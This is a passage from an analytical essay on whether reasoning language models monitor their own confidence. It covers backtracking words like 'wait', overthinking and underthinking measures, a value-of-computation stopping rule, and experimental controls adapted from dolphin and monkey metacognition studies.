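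Tsui traces the difference to training text. In typical training sets for ordinary assistants, the median example contains no correcting words such as "wait" or "however", while in two large collections of reasoning traces the medians are 30 and 170. He trained an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 reasoning traces, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the traces weren't about mathematics, while most of the test questions were, so the model can't have learned much arithmetic from the traces and seems instead to have learned to recheck its work.

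However, these were planted errors, so the experiment tests proofreading rather than a response to the model's own uncertainty. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) has the same limitation. Its theory of when reflection helps assumes that a model can locate early mistakes. The paper tests this assumption by asking a small Qwen model to find the first wrong step in solutions with one planted error. The model sometimes picked the exact step, but the prompt had already stated that there was an error.

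Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and not corrected. When he presented these as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the rest must be beyond the model's knowledge. The model may miss others because it checks for mistakes with the same weights that produced them.

### Revising without writing

All of these models write out their reasoning, so their backtracking could be only a way of writing, picked up from people who write "wait". *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* is relevant here because it studies a model that writes nothing while it reasons. The model has 3.5 billion parameters and passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly, 30 times in this study. Its training varied the number of passes, so researchers can read off the answer it would give after each one.

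When asked what starfish are classified as, the model first leans towards "fish" and then switches to "echinoderm". Such reversals occurred in 32% of cases across 260 four-option questions. In 72% of these reversals, the model dropped the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The paper compares this with 25% for chance, but its figures for the three wrong options add up to 100%, so a third is the better comparison. That total also means that the breakdown contains no reversals away from a right answer, either because there were none or because the paper didn't count them.

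Cases with a reversal were 34% more accurate than the others. The new answer was right in 52% of reversals, so if the 34% is a relative difference, the other cases were right about 39% of the time. If it means percentage points, they were right 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The paper concludes that revising makes the model more accurate, but this comparison can't show that, because questions that produce reversals may differ from the rest. The reversals themselves provide better evidence. In those the breakdown covers, stopping the model before the switch would always have given a wrong answer, while letting it continue gave a right one about half the time.

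So a model can revise an answer without imitating human hesitation. This counts against the view that revision has to be a pattern of text, though we can't tell from one small model with an unusual design what happens in models that write "wait". The revision also isn't evidence of a confidence signal. The early passes may favour whatever resembles the question, and later passes may add knowledge that takes longer to retrieve and outweighs that resemblance, without anything checking the first answer.

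### Does a useless check count?

Re-checking finished answers may not be metacognition if it rarely improves them. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) offers correlational evidence that it rarely does. In two distilled models, wrong answers on AIME contained more words like "wait" than right ones, and accuracy fell as the number of such words rose. But the paper also finds more of these words on harder sets of problems, so difficulty could again explain the link. Experiments that impose reconsideration or remove the backtracking signal avoid this problem, and they also found little or no benefit in several models.

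The conclusion still doesn't follow. A writer who feels that something is off in a letter may reread it three times and miss a doubled word each time, because she reads what she meant to write. Her doubt made her reread the letter, and premise 3 is only about that kind of cause, not about whether rereading finds the error.

The usefulness of checking bears on premise 4 instead, but the relevant measure is how much checking helped during training, which can differ greatly from how much it helps the finished model. Suppose that early in training 40% of a model's first answers are right, and that checking repairs a fifth of the wrong ones. Checking then adds 12 points of accuracy. Once 95% of first answers are right, the same checking adds only 1 point. Researchers who test the finished model will measure the 1-point gain, although the earlier 12-point gain shaped the behaviour. If the reward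 ignores length, further training does little to remove it.

Kang and colleagues found some evidence against this account. They compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In one, first answers became 7.7 points more accurate and later reflection added another 0.1. In the other, first answers improved by 4.6 points and reflection added 0.3. However, both models had already learned to imitate long reasoning traces, so they probably re-checked their answers before reinforcement learning began, and the comparison can't show how the habit first formed.

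Training models to imitate reasoning traces gave a similar result. The researchers cut correct traces after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, then trained two ordinary models on equal amounts of text from each version. Models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and nearly all of that gain (3.75 points) came from more accurate first answers. Adding more traces that correct a wrong answer didn't help either. Whatever the mixture, the models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time.

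Kang and colleagues suggest that re-checks in training text show a model several ways to solve a problem. If so, checks can help in training even if they never correct an answer at test time. This benefit wouldn't support premise 4, because it doesn't depend on the model checking when its confidence is low.

Puzzles with an undo move show more plainly that revising differs from checking. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026), eight models drew a path through a grid one step at a time, following rules about what the path must pass or enclose. When GPT-OSS 120B could take back moves, it reached the end of the grid in 94% of puzzles, up from 85%, but its solve rate was 5.8 percentage points lower. Taking back a move gets a model out of a visible dead end but doesn't test whether the path obeys the rules.

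A useful check would not establish premise 3 either. A model that substitutes all its solutions back into the original equations will catch many errors whether or not it was uncertain about them.

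## How much to think: overthinking, underthinking and the decision to stop

A model that checks every answer will catch some errors, but it will also use tokens on checks that find nothing. How long it should keep reasoning depends on the likely benefit and on the time and tokens it would use. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out this idea for computer programs around 1990. They treated a computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in what the program does next, minus the loss caused by the delay. A program should keep computing while that value is positive.

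### When another check is worth its cost

Let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Let p be the chance that the current answer is right, r the chance that a check repairs a wrong answer, s the chance that it spoils a right one, and c the cost of the check. Another check is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,r - p\,s > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{r-c}{r+s}$$

With r = 0.5, s = 0.02 and c = 0.05, the model should check any answer that has less than an 87% chance of being right. Suppose p is 0.6 after line 3 of the pencil trace. A check then gains 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.188 on average, almost four times c, so stopping there would be underthinking.

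The check in line 4 changes the answer. Under these numbers, a change is far more likely to correct a wrong answer (0.20) than to spoil a right one (0.012), so p rises to 0.20/0.212, or 94%. One more check would gain only about 0.01, too little to justify the extra computation, so lines 5 and 6 are overthinking.

If the check had instead confirmed 383, p would have risen only to 75%. Whether to check again would then depend on the method. A fresh method with r = 0.5 would gain about 0.11, while repeating the same method, which might have r = 0.1, would gain about 0.01. So confidence in the current answer isn't enough to decide when to stop. The model also needs to estimate what more work could achieve, and it should stop on a hopeless problem even if it is still unsure.

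Overthinking in this sense depends on what the model could know at the time. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, checking it is worthwhile even if it turns out to be right. Overthinking also depends on whether the standard is the user's or the training reward's. DeepSeek's reward for right answers included no penalty for length, so during training c was roughly zero up to the token limit. Much of what users call overthinking is good behaviour by the standard of that reward.

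(The formula looks only one check ahead. A long derivation may gain nothing until its last line, and a model that weighed each line separately would give up too early.)

### Two scores, both computed in hindsight

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, introduced a measure of overthinking called outcome efficiency:

$$\text{outcome efficiency} = \text{average over all responses of}\;\; a \cdot \frac{F}{L}$$

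A response's score is aF/L, where F is the number of tokens up to the first right answer, L is the total number of tokens, and a is 1 if the response contains a right answer and 0 otherwise. When the researchers asked QwQ-32B-Preview for 2 + 3, it reached the answer after 39 tokens but continued to 901, going through 13 solutions that included binary and Roman numerals. Its score was 39/901, or 4.3%.

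QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, both now old models, scored 42% to 52% on three sets of mathematics problems for efficiency, measured by counting every token after the first right answer as waste. This would be fair only if the model could tell that the answer was right. A model that followed the value rule perfectly would still score below 100%, because it would check some right answers that it had reason to doubt.

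Two of their observations suggest poor regulation. First, DeepSeek-R1 wrote more solutions per problem on easy competition questions (4.6) than on hard ones (3.9), although doubt should be rarer on the easy ones. Checks on easy problems also take less computation, which might justify some of the difference. The newer models that Cheng and colleagues studied, however, interrupted themselves less on grade-school arithmetic than on competition problems. Second, DeepSeek-R1's second solution often repeated the method of the first, and the third then tried a new one. A model that chose its checks by their value would usually try the new method first.

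Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, measured underthinking in wrong responses only. They split each response wherever the model changed its approach, and had two other models judge which of the resulting "thoughts" could lead to the right answer if pursued. The underthinking score is

$$\text{underthinking score} = \text{average over wrong responses of}\;\; 1 - \frac{F}{L}$$

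where F now runs to the end of the first promising thought. A response without one adds zero. In their example, the first of 25 thoughts was promising and ended at token 411 of 7,681, so the score is 1 − 411/7681 = 0.946. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 37% on AIME 2024 and 65% on the hardest MATH500 problems. Over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one promising thought.

I wouldn't put much weight on the 70% figure. The judges saw the right answer, which makes a path look easier to complete than it was for the model. In a test on 90 thoughts, they also approved about 18% of the bad ones. If a response contains ten bad thoughts and the judges' errors are independent, the chance that they approve at least one is 1 − 0.818¹⁰, or 87%. Errors on the same problem probably aren't independent, so the true chance is lower, but judging errors could still account for a good part of the 70%. Better evidence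 comes from an intervention in which the researchers lowered the probability of words that mark a change of approach. Accuracy rose without any retraining, so at least some of the changes must have come too soon.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) measures overthinking and underthinking with a single number, the harmonic mean of accuracy on hard questions and a score on easy questions that accounts for the amount of reasoning. A model can't do well just by being brief. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 without long reasoning scored 97.4 on the easy questions but 32.1 on the hard ones, for a combined score of 48.3.

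### Length across problems and length across attempts

A model could write 300 tokens on every easy problem and 3,000 on every hard one, regardless of how the attempt was going. Its effort would match difficulty perfectly without any monitoring, because it would only need to detect a difficulty cue in the question. All attempts at the same problem share that cue, so only differences among those attempts can show whether the model adjusts its effort to how an attempt is going.

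Most findings about adaptive effort compare different problems. *SmartSwitch* (2025) reports that six reasoning models abandoned lines of reasoning too early more often on harder problems. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that on questions about what other people believe, errors cluster among extremely long responses, especially on the hardest test. Either pattern could appear in models that are similar to the imaginary model but make more errors.

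In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses to each question from two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the other, DeepScaleR, trained by reinforcement learning. They then ranked each set of ten by length. On both grade-school arithmetic and the harder MATH set, accuracy was highest among the shorter responses and fell as responses got longer. The most accurate responses were the shortest or second-shortest in three of the four combinations of model and test, and the fourth-shortest in the other. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy similarly rose and then fell with length on several AIME problems.

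If a model keeps working when an attempt is going badly, its longest attempts will be the ones that are going badly, and accuracy will fall with length. But accuracy would also fall with length if each extra step were another chance to make a mistake, or if the model sometimes got stuck in a loop. The MATH results are also harder to interpret because Su and colleagues stopped responses at about 8,000 tokens. Wrong responses averaged over 6,100 tokens in one model and 6,500 in the other, so many probably hit the limit before giving an answer. The limit explains less of the fall in accuracy on arithmetic, where responses were much shorter.

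Their most useful comparison is of how much each of the two models wrote on MATH questions that were easy for both or for only one. They called a question easy for a model if all ten of the model's responses were right.

| MATH questions | Tokens, DeepScaleR | Tokens, distilled model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy for both | 1,691 | 2,323 |
| Easy only for DeepScaleR | 2,833 | 4,012 |
| Easy only for the distilled model | 2,962 | 3,126 |

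Each model wrote most on the questions that only the other one found easy. If length depended entirely on cues that predict error for any solver, we would expect the last two rows to come in the same order for both models, and they don't. This is modest evidence that length depends on difficulty for the particular model, since the gap for DeepScaleR is small and Su and colleagues tested each row only against the questions easy for both. The pattern also doesn't require a signal of uncertainty, because a question that isn't easy for a model produces some failed attempts, and those may run long for any of the reasons above.

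### Human solving times

A model can write longer reasoning traces for harder problems without being rewarded for doing so. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small transformer from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a log of how a search algorithm called A* had solved it. The number of operations A* needs is an exact measure of a maze's difficulty. On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and its traces were longer where A*'s were longer. On mazes built in a sufficiently different way, trace length no longer followed difficulty. On grids with no walls at all, the model solved 5 out of 100 and sometimes wrote until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

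Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning length depends on how close a problem is to the training data, not on its difficulty. This seems right for their model, and it is a clear case of habit. But the model learned only by imitation, and an empty grid is unlike anything in its training data. The experiment shows that a correlation between length and difficulty can come from copying. It doesn't show whether the correlation has the same source in models trained by reinforcement learning.

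Those models also tend to produce longer traces for problems that take people longer to solve. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared trace lengths with human solving times. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the study used seven kinds of problem. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and puzzles about transforming colored grids took the most. For DeepSeek-R1, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives an average correlation of 0.57 within a kind of problem and a correlation of 0.97 across kinds, though the second figure rests on only seven points.

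In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that the models may have learned from examples in which harder problems had longer solutions. When they varied the length of GPT-OSS 120B's traces or removed them, accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much for single-digit addition as for double-digit addition, which takes people longer.

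Hu and Wang reply with a finer test of arithmetic in two GPT-OSS models. They compared harder and easier versions of sums, such as those with and without carrying, and the models produced more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Like people, GPT-OSS 120B took reliably longer on sums with carrying when they were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. A general habit of writing a lot wouldn't explain this, though a learned association between certain kinds of sum and certain lengths might.

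A close match between a model's effort and human solving times does not support metacognition, though. Problems that take people a long time are hard for solvers in general, and a difficulty cue picks up that general difficulty. The closer the match, the less of the model's effort is left for a signal specific to that model to explain. Hu and Wang also generated only one trace per problem at each setting, without randomness, so they had no separate attempts to compare.

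Hu and Wang cite earlier work by Hu and others in which the average correlation with human times was 0.64 in models trained by reinforcement learning and 0.34 in students distilled from them. Distillation may therefore preserve long traces but lose some of the fit between length and difficulty.

### Does less effort on the hardest problems mean giving up too soon?

Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported an exception to the usual pattern in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave reasoning models puzzles of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. As the puzzles grew, the models' reasoning traces got longer at first, but they got shorter near the size at which the models stopped solving them, even though the models had tokens left. The researchers saw this as a basic limit on how these models scale their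 effort.

Critics, most prominently Alex Lawsen in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that some of the failures came from the test. A Tower of Hanoi with n discs needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At ten tokens per move, listing the moves takes about 10,000 tokens for 10 discs but over 300,000 for 15, which is more than the models could write. Some larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but the scoring still counted them as failures. These are good objections to the results for the largest puzzles, but they don't explain failures on smaller puzzles that had short solutions.

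Under the value rule, the drop in effort could also be reasonable, because a model should stop when r is close to zero, however unsure it is. A model that could detect hopeless attempts would write less on puzzles of the sizes it can no longer solve. But so would a model that had not learned to write longer solutions for puzzles of those sizes.

Su and colleagues found a smaller version of the same pattern. DeepScaleR wrote 5,846 tokens on average on MATH questions that neither it nor the distilled model ever solved, and 6,646 on questions that it sometimes solved but the distilled model never did. They suggest that the model may not recognize how hard the hardest questions are, and call this underthinking. But a short trace that ends in a wrong answer is underthinking only if a longer one had a reasonable chance of reaching the right answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that DeepSeek-R1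 almost always failed to multiply numbers of more than 12 digits, however long its trace, so more reasoning apparently wouldn't have helped there.

### How people decide to stop

The psychologist Rakefet Ackerman proposed in her diminishing criterion model that people begin a problem aiming for high confidence and accept less as time passes, up to a limit on how long they are willing to spend. Her experiments seem to support this, because people were less confident in the answers that had taken them longer. If their target had stayed fixed, they would have been about as confident in slow answers as in quick ones.

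Lowering the confidence criterion over time can be a sensible way to stop. Each failed attempt is a reason to expect less from the next one, so r falls. With c and s as before, checking stops being worthwhile at 87% confidence when r is 0.5, 68% when it is 0.2, and 42% when it is 0.1. The value rule is enough to explain the falling criterion, without assuming fatigue or impatience.

Cheng and colleagues saw that some traces end with remarks about time spent. Unless they are stock phrases, these remarks are what a diminishing criterion would look like in text. Stated confidence tends to rise along a trace, which is consistent with a diminishing criterion because in Ackerman's model confidence also rises until it meets the falling criterion. If the criterion does diminish, longer traces of the same problem should end with less confidence than shorter ones.

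The length of the trace so far could act as a signal, since it comes from the model's own attempt and Su and colleagues' results suggest that it predicts failure. But according to *Metacognition in LLMs*, DeepSeek-R1 seems unable to keep track of this length, so the signal may not be usable.

### Effort settings and length penalties

A model can also write more or less for reasons unrelated to how its attempt is going. A user or a router (a program that sorts incoming questions) may choose an effort setting. *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* (Laurent, 2026), a survey of providers, lists an effort setting at OpenAI and a token budget for Google's Gemini 2.5. Anthropic is replacing its token budget with an adaptive effort setting on its newest models. These providers and DeepSeek bill reasoning tokens at the same rate as visible output, so for a customer the cost c is an amount of money.

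Such settings can greatly change the cost of reasoning. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that in one decision task, GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium. In the same paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning cost about three times as much when the choice came with a default option, even though the effort setting was unchanged. A model can therefore vary its effort within a setting, but a default option is a feature of the problem, not a sign of how the attempt is going.

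Hu and Wang found almost no difference in length between low and high effort for the GPT-OSS models on arithmetic. They propose that the setting acts as a ceiling, and that training determines how much of the allowance a model uses on each problem. The match with human solving times was also the same at every setting, which they take as a sign that it is robust. But by their own standard, a manipulation that barely changes length can't show much about what depends on length.

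Developers can also penalize long traces during training, as Wei and Kim did in their graph model. This might teach a model to stop sooner everywhere, or only where it is confident. We can't tell which from the average length of its traces.

Su and colleagues tried a crude version, training their models to prefer the shorter of two responses to the same question, whether or not either was correct. Length fell by roughly 30% to 60%, and accuracy fluctuated without falling much. Most of the reduction came from incorrect responses, which had been much longer before training, while correct ones shrank by 10% to 25%. The training contained no information about correctness, so it gave the models no direct way to learn when an answer was good enough to stop at. The reduction therefore doesn't show that they learned to abandon hopeless attempts.

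### What early stopping saves

The remaining possibility is that a model regulates its effort within the trace, using a signal about the current attempt. The steering experiments support this for the models Cheng and colleagues studied, because pushing activations towards confidence shortened the reasoning. Probes suggest that models could use such a signal much more than they do.

Boppana and colleagues used their probe to stop DeepSeek-R1 as soon as its confidence in one option passed a threshold, and took that option as the answer. Their abstract reports token savings of up to 80% on recall questions and 30% on science questions, with similar accuracy. The detailed results differ slightly. A 95% threshold saved 68% of tokens on recall questions and an 80% threshold saved 50% on science questions, both with 97% of the original performance. A model that originally got 90% of questions right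 would then get about 87% right, and whether the saved tokens justify that loss depends on c.

As with Zhang and colleagues' probe, the activations hold information that the model could use to stop sooner but doesn't. Khullar and Panda, in *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently*, likewise report that reasoning traces can be compressed and that certain internal directions are associated with inefficiency. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this would be monitoring with weak control.

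The models may still be able to use the signal. When training doesn't penalize length, a model that stopped at the probe's threshold would gain nothing from saving tokens and would get wrong the few answers that later reasoning would have corrected.

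## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

A probe can show that a model's activations predict whether its answer is right, but not that those activations cause the model to write "wait". Psychologists who study animals have faced the same problem since the 1990s, when they began letting animals decline hard questions. Several of their controls can also be used with language models.

### The dolphin and the third paddle

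J. David Smith and colleagues reported the first of these experiments in 1995. A bottlenosed dolphin heard a tone and pressed one paddle if the tone was 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower. The dolphin made more mistakes as the lower tones approached 2,100 hertz. The researchers then added a third paddle, which the dolphin could press to replace the current trial with a very easy one. The dolphin seldom pressed it after clearly low tones and pressed it more often as the tones got close to 2,100 hertz.

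The dolphin may have declined trials because it was unsure, or because it had learned that tones just below 2,100 hertz rarely led to a reward. Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, points out that the experiment can't separate these explanations because difficulty and pitch always went together. He suggests testing the dolphin on a new range, with 3,100 hertz against anything from 2,200 to 3,099. A dolphin that had learned about particular tones would have to learn again which ones to decline, whereas one that responded to its own uncertainty would go on declining the hard trials.

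Hampton calls information like pitch public, because any observer could use it, and contrasts it with private signals, which only the animal has and which give it an advantage over an observer. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you can search your memory and judge whether you know it better than your colleague can. But if a friend asks whether you, an expert in psychology, could answer his six-year-old's question about the subject, he can judge that about as well as you can. In a language model, the corresponding contrast is between a confidence signal, which is private, and a difficulty cue, which is public.

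Hampton describes three ways to pass such a test without a private signal. All of them have counterparts in reasoning models.

| What could guide the animal | Counterpart in a reasoning model | Control in animal research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A feature of the stimulus, such as pitch | A difficulty cue in the problem or the text | New stimuli |
| The animal's own visible behaviour, such as wavering between two paddles | A hedge or a long detour in the model's own trace | Choice before the test appears |
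| Competition between responses: an animal with no strong urge to answer is free to do something else | Competition between "wait" and the marker that ends the trace | Choice before or after the test |

The competition in the last row is built into language models because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. Suppose that only "wait" and the end marker can come next. The model gives each a score, and the probability of "wait" depends on the difference between the scores:

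$$p(\text{wait}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s_{\text{end}} - s_{\text{wait}}}}$$

If the end marker's score is 2 higher than that of "wait", "wait" has a probability of 12%. If the end marker's score then falls by 2 while the score of "wait" stays the same, the probability of "wait" rises to 50%. A model could therefore interrupt itself more when it is unsure, even if doubt never directly raises the score of "wait". This would still be regulation by a confidence signal if training had tied stopping to confidence because confidence predicts success. So in a model, competition is less a rival explanation than another way the confidence signal could act.

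### New stimuli, earlier choices and delayed feedback

Hampton (2001) combined several controls in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test on it. A correct answer earned a favourite food, and declining the test earned a guaranteed but less desirable reward. On some trials the monkey had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take.

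The pictures were new every day, and the monkeys chose before they saw the test, so neither familiar pictures nor wavering over the answer could guide them. Hampton also ran trials with no picture to remember, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined those. They also declined more often after longer delays. He considers a private signal the most likely explanation, but only tentatively. A monkey might, for example, recognize from its posture or arousal that it had been paying attention.

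Another control is to give feedback only after a series of trials, so that no single choice has its own reward or penalty. Couchman and colleagues (2010) did this with monkeys, which still avoided the most difficult trials. The researchers argued that simple learning from reward couldn't explain this, but Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, showed that a simple reinforcement learning model could reproduce their key findings.

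Le Pelley's result matters for reasoning models because they too usually get one score for a whole solution. Reward could have shaped where "waits" occur even though individual "waits" aren't rewarded.

Smith, Beran and colleagues accept that some of the methods used with animals leave room for such explanations. In *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) nevertheless describe a current consensus that great apes and some macaques monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, while the evidence for capuchin monkeys remains unclear. They add that people may also rely on external cues when they judge what they know, so an animal's use of such cues shouldn't automatically rule out metacognition. Likewise, a model's use of difficulty cues shouldn't automatically rule it out if the model also responds to a confidence signal.

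One experiment they review resembles backtracking more than declining does. An experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in the animal's view and sometimes behind a screen, and the animal can bend down and look through the tubes before choosing. Apes look more often when they haven't seen where the food went. When looking takes more effort, they cut down on needless looks but keep most of the necessary ones. A developer could run a similar test by raising the length penalty during training. A model that monitors itself should first drop re-checks of answers it is confident in.

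### How difficulty can imitate confidence

The dolphin's problem appears in any study that pools easy and hard questions. Suppose a model attempts 500 hard problems and 500 easy ones. It backtracks on 60% of the hard problems and 20% of the easy ones, whatever its confidence. Its confidence is low on 80% of the hard problems and 20% of the easy ones.

| | Low confidence | High confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
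| Hard problems | 240 of 400 backtrack (60%) | 60 of 100 backtrack (60%) |
| Easy problems | 20 of 100 backtrack (20%) | 80 of 400 backtrack (20%) |
| All problems | 260 of 500 backtrack (52%) | 140 of 500 backtrack (28%) |

Confidence has no effect on how often the model backtracks. In the bottom row, the model backtracks nearly twice as often when its confidence is low, but only because hard problems make both low confidence and backtracking more common. The difference disappears when we compare problems of equal difficulty.

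Controlling for difficulty works only as well as difficulty is measured. Suppose the researchers mislabel a random fifth of the hard problems as easy and a random fifth of the easy ones as hard. Their "hard" group then contains 400 hard problems and 100 easy ones. In that group, the model backtracks on 196 of the 340 problems where its confidence is low (58%) and 64 of the 160 where it is high (40%). A gap of 18 percentage points remains after the control, even though confidence has no effect on backtracking.

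Real measures of difficulty are probably at least this noisy, so a small effect of confidence that remains after statistical controls is weak evidence. Holding difficulty fixed in the experimental design is better.

### Repeated attempts at one problem

Researchers can test whether a model's own uncertainty affects backtracking by sampling many traces of the same problem. Each time the model proposes an answer, they would record its confidence just before it generates the next word, and then whether it backtracks. If uncertainty affects backtracking, the model should backtrack more often after less confident proposals. The test would take little compute. About 385 independent proposals in each confidence group would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between backtracking rates of 50% and 40%.

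All the attempts are now at the same problem, but their text still differs. One may contain "17 × 4 = 58" and another "17 × 4 = 68", and any reader could react to the mistake. So the comparison also needs a second language model that reads each partial trace and estimates how likely the latest proposed answer is to be wrong. If difficulty cues explain backtracking, controlling for this estimate should remove the link between backtracking and the reasoning model's own confidence. If habit explains it, there should be no such link among proposed answers with similar wording and position.

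The entropy studies by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro and by Yan and colleagues each have only part of this design. Cheng and colleagues report that stated confidence correlates with stopping at 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 among proposals within the same trace. The maximum possible values are about 0.59 and 0.57. If differences in difficulty between problems had produced the correlation, it should have shrunk within a trace, but it didn't. Position in the trace could still explain it.

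### Another model's uncertainty as a rival

Hampton's example of the friend with the six-year-old suggests a more direct test, which is to give two models the same partial traces and measure how uncertain each one is and how likely each is to write "wait". If "wait" depends on private signals, each model's uncertainty should predict its own use of "wait" better than the other model's uncertainty does.

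Both comparisons are necessary because one model's uncertainty may simply be easier to measure. Writing r(A, B) for the correlation between A's uncertainty and B's interruptions, the advantage of a model's own signal is

$$D = \big[r(A,A) + r(B,B)\big] - \big[r(A,B) + r(B,A)\big]$$

If A's uncertainty correlates at 0.4 with both models' interruptions and B's uncertainty correlates at 0.2 with both, D is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. A's uncertainty is the better measure of public difficulty, though A would seem to have a private signal if one looked only at A's interruptions. If each model's uncertainty correlates at 0.4 with its own interruptions and 0.2 with the other model's, D is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

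A positive D doesn't quite prove monitoring. If A is bad at geometry, training could have taught it to write "wait" whenever a problem includes a triangle. A's uncertainty would also be high on those problems, while B's might not be. Running the test on repeated attempts at a single problem would remove this possibility, because every attempt would include the triangle.

Kumaran and colleagues measured difficulty by GPT-4o's own accuracy. Two models with different weaknesses would provide the outside observer that their experiment lacked.

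### Identical text, different activations

Steering is a stronger test than either comparison because it changes the confidence signal and leaves every word of the trace in place. If "wait" depends only on the text or on position and phrasing, steering shouldn't affect whether the model writes it. Cheng and colleagues ran this test in three reasoning models and found large effects. It is still unclear whether the signal has much influence at the values it takes without steering.

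Researchers could record how much the activations normally vary along the confidence direction across many attempts at the same problem. They could then copy the value from a shaky attempt into a sound one, or hold it at its average, while staying within that normal range. The own-uncertainty explanation predicts that copying the value will make the model interrupt itself more often, and that holding it at its average will weaken the link between backtracking and mistakes.

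Existing studies steer activations with very different strengths. Cheng and colleagues' strongest steering adds a vector as long as the average activation. In their experiment on declining to answer, Kumaran and colleagues added vectors only 1.5% to 6% as long as the average activation, and still changed the model's choices considerably. Even a 6% vector could push activations outside their natural range, though, if they hardly vary in that direction.

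Cheng and colleagues compared steered confidence ratings with the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the models' normal ratings. This is a useful check, but the normal range of the activations would be a better limit, because a steered model might give an ordinary rating while its activations are in a state that no text would produce.

The intervention should also leave the model's skill intact. Subias and colleagues describe studies of monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in which memory or perception was dissociated from the monkeys' judgments about it. The equivalent in a model would be changing when it re-checks 17 × 4 without changing how often it gets the answer right. If both change, the intervention may only have disrupted the model.

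### Fluency and planted errors

People often mistake ease of processing, or fluency, for correctness. A model that does the same would write "wait" after a correct step just because the step was awkwardly worded. This mistake would be evidence for monitoring, because it would show that the model relies on a fallible signal from its own processing. Subias and colleagues make a similar point about macaques, which overestimate or underestimate their performance in response to indirect cues. Beran and Friedlein, who had monkeys bet on their success in a memory test, note in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency* that there is very little research on fluency in animals.

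For a model, one can vary wording and correctness separately:

| | Familiar wording | Awkward wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 17 × 4 = 68 | The fourfold of 17 comes to 68 |
| Wrong | 17 × 4 = 58 | The fourfold of 17 comes to 58 |

A signal that evaluates correctness should make "wait" more likely in the bottom row, and a fluency signal should make it more likely in the right-hand column. The four versions contain no hedges, because words like "I think" would themselves be a cue to check.

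There are two complications. First, a wrong number is usually less probable than the right one, so an error also makes the text less fluent. The experiment therefore needs mistakes that come naturally to the model, such as a 58 that it gives nearly the same probability as 68. Second, any reader might find "the fourfold of 17" odd and reread it. One solution is to train a copy of the model on a few thousand solutions in the odd wording, until that wording is fluent for the copy, and then have the original and the copy read identical text. If fluency works as a private signal, the two models should interrupt themselves in different places, whereas the text-cue explanation predicts the same places. If the interruptions are habit, only the phrases that usually come before "wait" should matter, whether 58 or 68 follows.

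Jiang and colleagues' use of shortened variable names is close to a comparison within the top row, and Tsui's use of planted errors is close to a comparison between the rows. Crossing the two in one experiment would show whether a model's apparent sense of error is a reaction to wording.

### New subjects and new responses

The most persuasive evidence of metacognition in monkeys comes from experiments that change the task. In Brown's *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, monkeys that had learned to decline hard trials in perception tests also did so in memory tests. Brown treats this as provisional evidence that the monkeys use a general private cue such as uncertainty.

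For a model, the corresponding test would be to reward right answers in mathematics only, then give it questions about law or chemistry. If training strengthened a link between a general confidence signal and "wait", the link should also be stronger in the new subject. A model that had learned cues to mathematical difficulty should lose the pattern, and one that had learned a habit should write "wait" after its answers in any subject, right or wrong. However, no subject is really new to a model trained on much of the internet, so it may have learned where lawyers hesitate from human writing.

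Asking models to respond in an unfamiliar way avoids this problem better than asking them about an unfamiliar subject. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Christopher Ackerman (2025; not the psychologist behind the diminishing criterion model) had models choose between answering a question and passing it to an imaginary teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's right answers. The models were not asked to state their confidence.

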